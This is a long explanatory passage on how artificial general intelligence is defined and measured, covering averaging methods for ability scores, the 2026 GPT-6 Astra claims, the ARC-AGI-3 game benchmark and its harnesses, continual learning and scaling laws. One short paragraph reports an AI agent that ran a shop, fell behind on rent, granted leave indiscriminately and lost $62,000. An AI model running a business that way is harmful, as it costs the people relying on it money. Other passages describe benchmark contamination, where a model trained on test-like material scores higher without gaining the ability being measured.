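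A more basic worry is that human tests may not work on machines. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that an IQ test assumes its taker is not just a collection of programs for answering IQ questions, which is safe to assume of a person but not of a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet this objection by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to reword questions or write new ones. This guards against memorised answers, but it can't guarantee that a few small tasks indicate a broad ability in a machine, as they tend to in people.

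There is also some doubt about whether the score should cover the model alone or the whole system. Developers make up for missing long-term memory with a very large context window, and for unreliable recall with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality, partly because a context window can't cope with weeks of accumulated experience. Their objection is reasonable if we want to know what the model can do, but less so if, like Dertouzos, we are asking about the whole system.

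### How the choice of average changes the verdict

Adding up the points gives a total of 57, which suggests the system is more than halfway to human breadth, but this method assumes that perfect mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects that assumption and recalculates the results with stricter averages.

With each ability marked out of 100, the arithmetic mean is the sum of the ten marks divided by ten. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals (1/mark), and punishes low marks even more. All three belong to one family:

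M(p) = (the average of markᵖ)^(1/p),

where p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p = −1 the harmonic mean, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati's own score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined score | 7 | 24 |

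(Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.) The geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handled a zero. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero too, so Fourati replaced that score with a tiny positive number. A number a million times smaller would have given a geometric mean of about 4.

The effect of a modest improvement in one ability depends heavily on how the scores are averaged. Suppose GPT-5 had scored 30 out of 100 for memory storage instead of 0, with its other scores unchanged. Based on the published marks, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, its geometric mean from 0 to 54 and its harmonic mean from 0 to 49.

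The stricter averages fit the ordinary sense of "intelligent" poorly, although they do reflect a real weakness, since a system with no lasting memory is badly handicapped at many jobs. A blind person would get zero for vision, and so zero overall on the geometric mean. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, had an IQ of 112 when psychologists tested him two years later. He needed care for the rest of his life, but nobody concluded that he had no intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single total can mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

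### The "AGI era" of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that he had already announced this once that year and that his company profits from the excitement.

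Brockman was less definite when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to Huxiu's column *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), he replied that AGI no longer had any bearing on the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. The column adds that a fixed term has replaced the contract clause that depended on AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

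Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore set Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The list is very mixed. It includes Turing's imitation game, a "coffee test" in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and an employment test based on ordinary human jobs. Astra had strong results on several benchmarks:

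- 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs
- 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line
- 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with the help of tools

Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, but the games' makers said they were not claiming Astra was AGI. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the other proposed tests. The AGI Society found no generally accepted test of AGI and warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only put it into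 a form that a computer could check.

Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet at the end of 2024. A machine would have to:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies without making anything up
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
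5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. The tasks cover a good range, and those involving film plots and legal citations are sensible checks on common sense and honesty. But three of the ten require prize-winning work, so a machine that completed the other seven would still have to do at least one thing that hardly any human could do.

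Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra matched all human mental abilities. He told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things "that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at", a prediction that testers can check. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought that no definition of AGI was stable enough for the evidence to settle the matter. OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and she asked which humans it meant, and smarter at what.

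The answer depends heavily on which humans we compare systems with, the question Johnson raises. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that Google DeepMind grades systems against people skilled at each task. A system is a "competent" AGI if it beats half of those people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. By this standard, DeepMind's 2025 update recognised only "emerging" AGI. Most people would also fall short of "competent", since few of us match the average accountant, translator and programmer at their own work.

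Investors had another reason for doubt. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) cites economists who said that if explosive growth were coming, it should show up in real interest rates. That is a sensible test of economic forecasts, but a machine could be intelligent without causing a boom.

### Top scores and dependable work

Astra's results vary widely from test to test. The AGI Society lists scores of 97.6 per cent in research mathematics, 59.3 per cent on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These scores can't be compared directly, since some tests are much harder than others, but an employer who had seen only the highest would have had little idea what to expect on the other two.

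A high score also does not guarantee reliable work. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra could work on its own for 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

A high score can also hide how often a model makes things up. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 none of the four points available for avoiding invented facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, which VentureBeat describes as 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including business, health and law. A model may answer or decline to answer. The firm takes the questions that a model did not get right and works out the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

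hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Such a rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model fails to get right, so a rate of 60 per cent does not mean that 60 per cent of its answers are false. Suppose that one model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 60 per cent. It answers 240 of the other 400 wrongly and declines 160, so about 29 per cent of the answers it gives are false. Another model gets only 400 right but has a rate of 5 per cent, so it gives 30 wrong answers, and only about 7 per cent of its answers are false. The second model answers fewer questions correctly but is much better at declining those it would get wrong, an ability people also value in an intelligent colleague.

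### Jagged or merely strange

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks unevenness counts seriously against the systems. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she argues that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, whereas an AI system may excel at one problem and fail at another that looks almost the same. One of her examples is a sum from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the fruit doesn't matter. All the models in the study did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

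She also gives reasons to expect benchmarks to overstate machines' abilities. GPT-4 did far better on programming questions published before the end of its training than on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. Like the horse Clever Hans, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on an unintended cue. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors often measure the lesions that worry them.

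Some of these failures belong to older systems, and abilities are somewhat connected in machines too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found that many abilities improve together as developers use more computing power in training. This helps predict which of two models will be better overall, but it is much less help in predicting where the better one will fail, which is Mitchell's concern.

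Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that the pattern is odd but draw a different conclusion from it. By "strange" intelligence they mean a mixture of superhuman ability and surprising error that few people would show. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment.
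2. There are vastly many goals and environments, and any way of weighting them into one score is arbitrary.
3. Every intelligence has gaps. People can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads or hold much in working memory, but these gaps seem normal because everyone has them.

Therefore we cannot conclude from an error that looks absurd to us that a system lacks high general intelligence, if that error is our only evidence. On this view, even if Walsh found his task for an eight-year-old, Astra might still be highly intelligent. The argument also counts against enthusiasts, since we can infer little about what else a machine can do from an excellent result on an IQ test.

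GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks's abilities, so it scores at least as high however the abilities are weighted. But a person and a model are each better at some things, so which of them ranks higher depends on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to judging machines by the tasks that humans happen to favour. That may be a good reason for scientists to adopt a different concept of intelligence, but it doesn't change the ordinary one, in which everyday human tasks count heavily because people developed it for talking about each other.

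One strange failure is weak evidence of low intelligence on either view, while failures across much of daily life would be strong evidence. The two views are compatible, because Mitchell's examples mainly concern what we can infer from a success. Huxiu mentions an AI agent that ran a small shop in San Francisco, fell behind on the rent, granted leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. A shop owner who hires a clever human manager can normally assume that the manager will remember the rent, but has to check whether a machine will.

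## Learning from new experience

A clever manager who forgot to pay the rent in January would be unlikely to forget it in February. Some theorists think that intelligence is this ability to learn, and that skills are the result of using it. They would judge an accountant's intelligence by how readily she could learn something else, rather than by the tax law she has already learned.

François Chollet, a computer scientist who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, gave this view its best-known form in 2019. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains the three things he judged that efficiency against. Priors are what a learner knows about a task beforehand. Experience is the new, relevant information it gains while learning. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how much the situations it must handle differ from those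 it practised on. Chollet took these into account because developers can make a machine skilled just by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice.

Leaving out some detail, the definition for a single task is

intelligence ≈ skill reached × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full version averages over many tasks and measures the quantities by the lengths of computer programs. Suppose that a person and a program both learn a new card game and end up playing it equally well. The person knew only what cards and turns are, and played a few hands. The program's engineers built in strategies from similar games and let it practise until hardly any hand was new to it. With invented numbers:

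| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Difficulty | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Priors | 2 | 30 |
| Experience | 8 | 70 |
| Result | 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.08 | 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.001 |

The person scores 80 times as high, although nobody watching the two of them play could tell them apart.

Chollet's measure explains why people hesitate to call a chess program intelligent, but it does not count skill itself. An elderly judge who learns new software slowly but decides hard cases wisely is still intelligent in the ordinary sense. Chollet has made one part of the ordinary notion measurable, the part that best predicts how someone will cope with unfamiliar work.

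Priors are also hard to measure, since evolution shaped the human brain before any individual starts learning. Chollet's tests address this by relying only on "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist, which children have at birth or pick up very early. This stops a test from rewarding cultural knowledge directly, but it doesn't measure what other priors each test-taker has.

The computer scientist Pei Wang has argued since the 1990s that intelligence is the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power, must respond in time, and can't assume that its next task will resemble the last. Wang's definition therefore counts against a system that must compute for a very long time to learn from a few examples, while Chollet's formula does not penalise the long computation. Michael Timothy Bennett, writing in 2025, also treats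 intelligence as adaptation, and he pictures AGI as an artificial scientist that would choose its own experiments, work out what causes what, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it had found. A scientist often has to work out what the problem is, whereas in the card-game example somebody dealt the hands and explained the aim.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize built a test of roughly this kind. In its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one grid into the other. The newer test, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

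Players are told only to win. They have to find out what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. The designers banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries, to rule out success by luck.

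The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level as

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. It gets no credit for a level it doesn't finish. The score for each game is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. The total score is the average over all games.

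Suppose that an AI matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the last. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 32 per cent.

Another rule stops efficient play on early levels from making up for failing to complete later ones. An AI that completes four of the five levels can't score above 10/15, or 67 per cent, however well it plays them. The test counts only moves in the game as actions, not thinking, so it captures Chollet's "experience" fairly well but hardly captures Wang's scarce resources.

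ARC Prize set the baseline by testing 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could distort it. Switching to the median raised scores by only about half a percentage point, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

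At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize announced, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%" (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The human figure means that at least two people in a panel of about ten completed each game. ARC Prize's counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that panels solved every task in the earlier ARC-AGI-2, while the average individual solved 60 per cent. A machine that scores 100 per cent therefore does much better than a typical person.

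### From under 1 per cent to 100

ARC Prize compares models with a standard harness, minimal software that works the same way for every developer. The model receives the game state, chooses a move and can carry forward notes it writes. Since September, ARC Prize has also published results with a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own methods for preserving a model's earlier work.

| Announced in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
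|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July score for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* table also lists a score of 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2. This is presumably an adapter score, since the table gives adapter scores for the other two December models.

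The standard scores alone rose from almost nothing to 81 per cent in under nine months. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that machines would need far more exploration than people even when they began to finish the games.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact code for each game. A short line might record the turn number, the player's coordinates, that the player was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. Other lines listed the rules Astra had worked out and the steps of its plan. ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things, but less precisely. When engineers gave Astra a place to run programs, it also wrote software for particular games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program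 to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to what Bennett's artificial scientist would do, though in a very small world.

### Who earned the other 37 points

Astra had the same weights whether it scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent. What differed was how much of its own past it could use. OpenAI had run into the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, and explained it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026):

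1. The model works through the position in private text that outsiders don't see, then chooses a move.
2. The standard harness keeps the move and any brief note that goes with it, but throws the private text away.
3. On the next turn the model can see what it did, but not the plan or the reasoning behind it, and has to work out much of the game again.
4. Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest moves.

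OpenAI kept the private text and, instead of dropping old moves, condensed them into a summary, a method called "compaction". Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same games.

Saving the private text can't fully explain Astra's improvement. With reasoning set to "none", which should have left little private text to save, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and 35.2 per cent without it. Much of the difference probably comes from how the adapter handles long histories.

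The adapter contains no information about the games, so the model must have worked out the rules itself, and most of the credit should go to the model and its memory together. People in the San Francisco tests also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter seems the fairer test for comparing models with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, and it also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down.

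Some harnesses contain the engineers' own solutions. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built after studying three public games. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. ARC Prize published a harness that gets 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves. Chollet therefore accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rejects software made for the benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

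A harness called Schema falls between the two. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to get about 99 per cent on the public games from Claude models with unchanged weights. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result, which a first-time human player can't do. The model still discovers the rules of each game, but the engineers supplied the scientific method. By December Astra was using much of that method without being prompted to.

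### What success at the games leaves open

ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of AGI. ARC Prize's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite end. An action has the same effect every time, and there is always a way to win. A shop manager has no such guarantees, and may not find out for months whether a decision was good. ARC Prize is preparing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, meant to test invention.

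A developer could also make the test's tasks familiar to a model by generating huge numbers of similar games and training the model on them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. Those puzzles encode colours as numbers, and a Google model used the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.

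Astra's learning was also expensive. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra did better than people by Chollet's measure of experience, but a follower of Wang would want to know how well it could play on a human budget.

### Learning that disappears

Everything that Astra learned about a game went into its context window or its notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that is an especially clear example of this. The agent tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file which guesses it has confirmed, which it has ruled out and which code is worth reusing. The file is kept when the context window fills up. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3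 leaderboard, and none of its weights changed in response to the test games.

This is learning by most ordinary standards, since the agent plays level 5 better for having played level 4. But a person who spends years on puzzle games also gets better at puzzle games in general. The model's weights are the same in its thousandth game as in its first, so it can benefit from earlier games only through whatever notes the harness gives it. Notes work well for facts such as "the red block opens the door" but less well for skills, as in Ryle's example of a stupid chess player who memorises every maxim and still plays badly.

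The obvious solution is to keep training the model while it is in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to single-digit numbers, then trained it to add two. It soon lost the ability to add one.

A network with only two weights is enough to show why. Suppose that its output is

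w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂,

and that its first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The second task is to output 3 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Now w₂ has no effect on the output, so training leaves it alone and raises w₁ to 3. The network gets the second task right, but on the first it now gives 3 + 1 = 4. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would have solved both. Training on the second task alone never finds them, because nothing in that task penalises a mistake on the first.

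Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents this, and developers do it when they first train a model. But repeating much of that training every time a user corrects a mistake would be too expensive, so researchers have tried several other approaches.

**External memory** improves a model's notes without changing its weights, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the 2026 ARC Prize for papers, gave a model a complete record of its observations and actions and let it search the record with code. The method's weakness is that the model must recognise that something in the record is relevant before it can look it up.

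**Training during use** changes a system's weights for the current task. For an ARC puzzle, a system typically varies the worked examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours, then trains briefly on these variations before it answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with the winning entries in two successive years, which scored 53.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. (The 2026 winner reached 91.25 per cent.) An extreme example, CompressARC, starts each puzzle with 76,000 random weights and trains only on that puzzle. It takes about 20 minutes and solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. This is remarkable for so small a network with so few examples, but it retains nothing it has learned for the next puzzle.

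Making the new training last is harder. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts, then retested it on general questions it had been able to answer before. When they adjusted all its weights, its score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent. When they trained only a small set of extra weights, a common method that uses less computing power, the score fell by 71 per cent. When they changed only the few memory slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text, it learned just as many new facts and the score fell by only 11 per cent, though losses of that size would still add up if they happened every week.

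**Layered update speeds** are based on the idea from neuroscience that the brain learns new things quickly in one system and consolidates them slowly in another. In 2025, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google built an experimental model called Hope, in which some parts change often as it reads text and others change rarely. New material can then alter the fast parts without immediately overwriting what the slow parts hold. Hope did somewhat better than standard networks of similar size on tests of language and long texts. But the models were small, and such tests don't show whether a system could keep learning a job for a year.

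### How much a child hears

Models also need far more language than children do. Researchers in this area often estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed for human in Jones and Bergen's games, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

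The comparison slightly overstates children's advantage, because they also see, touch and drop the things that people talk to them about, and a word count leaves out these experiences. A model can also more or less handle contract law, organic chemistry and forty programming languages, which no 13-year-old can. The best small models trained on 100 million words or fewer can usually tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so grammar, at least, takes much less text than developers normally use. Still, children learn to reason about everyday life from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a model, and nobody knows how to train a network to do the same.

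Astra therefore learned the games efficiently only after an extremely inefficient education. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves but not what the player learned beforehand, whereas Chollet's formula would put the training text in the denominator along with the moves. Human players also arrive with a few decades of experience, but with nothing like trillions of words. Astra can fairly count as a quick learner in the everyday sense, since employers don't mark down a capable recruit for a long education. It does less well in Chollet's stricter sense, particularly in fields with little training text. He and his colleagues argue that a model's ability to reason still depends on how well its training covered the subject, and that human reasoning isn't limited in the same way.

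### A man who could not form new memories

Scientists knew Henry Molaison, the amnesic patient with an IQ of 112, as H.M. until his death in 2008. He could remember something for as long as he kept his attention on it. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he still remembered it 15 minutes later. He explained that the digits add up to 17, so he could remember the 8, subtract it to get 9, and split the 9 into 5 and 4. About a minute after his attention moved elsewhere, he had forgotten the number, the scheme and that anyone had asked him to remember a number.

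The scheme was still clever after he had forgotten it. His case is therefore strong evidence that a system can be intelligent in the ordinary sense even if it remembers nothing of yesterday's conversation.

Molaison's case doesn't show that a mind could do without lasting change altogether. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes on each of three successive days, although he never remembered having tried it before. So he could still gain lasting skills, which a model with frozen weights can't do by itself. He had also learned normally until he was 27. Those years can be compared to a model's training, but his brain kept changing afterwards in ways that a frozen model does not.

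He could not have done a job like running a shop, because by the afternoon he would have forgotten what he had promised a supplier that morning. A notebook would have helped only a little, since he would have had to remember that it existed and then find the right page. But a harness can give a model its notes before every step, and the model can take in several hundred pages of them at once.

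## How the advances since 2000 came about

No program in 2000 could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and keep its own notes on them. Dertouzos thought that intelligent machines were not close, because he saw no critical technology on the horizon and believed that faster machines need not be smarter. Readers can check both reasons against the history of the methods behind present systems.

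A breakthrough is most usefully defined here as a new idea or method without which more computing power, data and engineering would not bring the ability in question. Scaling means using more computing power, data and weights with much the same method. Engineering makes a known method run reliably or cheaply, for instance by spreading one training run over thousands of chips. An advance was not a breakthrough, however much it helped, if the ability would have come anyway with the previous year's methods and growth in everything else. The distinction is rarely clear, because an idea that cuts the computing power needed a thousandfold looks like a breakthrough to anyone who doesn't have enough to use the old method.

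### Seven advances

Training software uses backpropagation to calculate which way to change each weight. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986, though others had found it earlier. The software measures the error at the network's output, then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. One backward pass covers every weight, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take a million runs per correction for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation made it practical to train networks with layers between input and output, and developers still train language models with it. By the end of the 1990s, a system built around such a network was reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States.

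Networks that read a sequence one item at a time could hardly learn that an early word matters to a much later one, because each step multiplies the error signal by some factor as it travels back. If the factor is 0.9, after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003 of its original size. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution called long short-term memory (LSTM). It adds memory cells whose contents pass from step to step with a factor of 1, and gates that learn what to let in and out. Almost twenty years later, LSTM networks ran speech recognition on phones and Google's translation service.

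Yoshua Bengio, Réjean Ducharme and Pascal Vincent presented the most direct ancestor of today's language models at a conference in Denver late in 2000, within three months of Dertouzos's column. Earlier programs mostly predicted a word by counting how often it had followed the previous two, and did badly with combinations that weren't in their training text. Bengio's network learned a list of numbers for each word, and words with similar uses ended up with similar lists. After training on "the nurse parked the van", it could therefore give a reasonable probability to "the doctor parked the lorry". It modestly outperformed the counting methods. Training a later version on about 14 million words of news took 40 processors about three weeks. LLaMa-3.1-405B was trained on roughly a million times as much text.

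In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used two graphics cards, made for video games, to train a network of 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five or six days. In that year's main image-recognition contest, the right label was missing from their network's five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The basic design went back to the 1980s. The main changes since then were faster chips and more photographs, along with some useful training tricks.

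An LSTM has to finish with one word before it starts on the next, so thousands of processors can't easily share the work on a single text. The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, removed this limit. In a language model it works like this:

1. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all the earlier ones. Each comparison gives a score.
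3. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. In "she sat on the river bank", the token "bank" might give "river" a share of 0.6.
4. It adds up the values in those proportions, so the new representation of "bank" now carries a good deal of information about rivers.

During training, the network can do this for every position in a text at once, which suits graphics processors well. The comparison step, called attention, had appeared in 2014 as an addition to older translation networks.

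Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computing power. This let a laboratory estimate how well an expensive model would predict text before paying to train it.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning reached the public in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment in which this kind of training, using problems with checkable answers, raised a model's score on an American mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. IBM's Gerald Tesauro had used the same general method in the early 1990s to train a network that played backgammon almost as well as the best human players. Applying it to reasoning required a language model that already got some answers right, because the method works by rewarding successes and a network with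 random weights would never stumble on a correct proof.

| Advance | Position in September 2000 | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1986) | In textbooks and in commercial use | Breakthrough |
| LSTM (1997) | Published, but few people used it | Breakthrough |
| Neural language model (2000) | Weeks from its first presentation | Breakthrough |
| Deep networks on graphics processors (2012) | Network design known; the cards were hard to use for anything but graphics | Scaling and engineering |
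| Transformer (2017) | Unknown, apart from distant relatives | New idea that made scaling affordable |
| Scaling laws (2020) | Bell Labs had fitted similar curves to small networks | Measurement |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024) | Method known, but no model good enough to use it on | New combination of known methods |

Dertouzos was therefore wrong that none of the critical technologies existed in 2000. Three of the seven were in print or about to be, and a good library would have held two of them. He was right about the transformer, which nobody had thought of. He also fairly reported what experts could recognise, since hardly anyone could have picked out the three as critical when neural networks were out of fashion and their results were modest.

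### What a scaling law predicts

The curves that Kaplan's team found describe a model's loss, which is the training penalty, −ln p for each token, averaged over text that the model has not seen. The best-known formula for predicting it comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

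- N is the number of weights.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because writers could always have chosen another word.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few weights.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann's team built a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Here is what the formula gives for a model of that size, and for one with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text:

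| Part of the loss | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion weights, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| Too few weights | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| Too little text | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| Total | 1.9367 | 1.8138 |

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the larger model needs 100 times as much computation. The part of the loss that developers can reduce falls by half, from 0.247 to 0.124, and the geometric mean of the probability given to the right token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent. Improvement along the curve is dependable, but the computation it requires grows very quickly.

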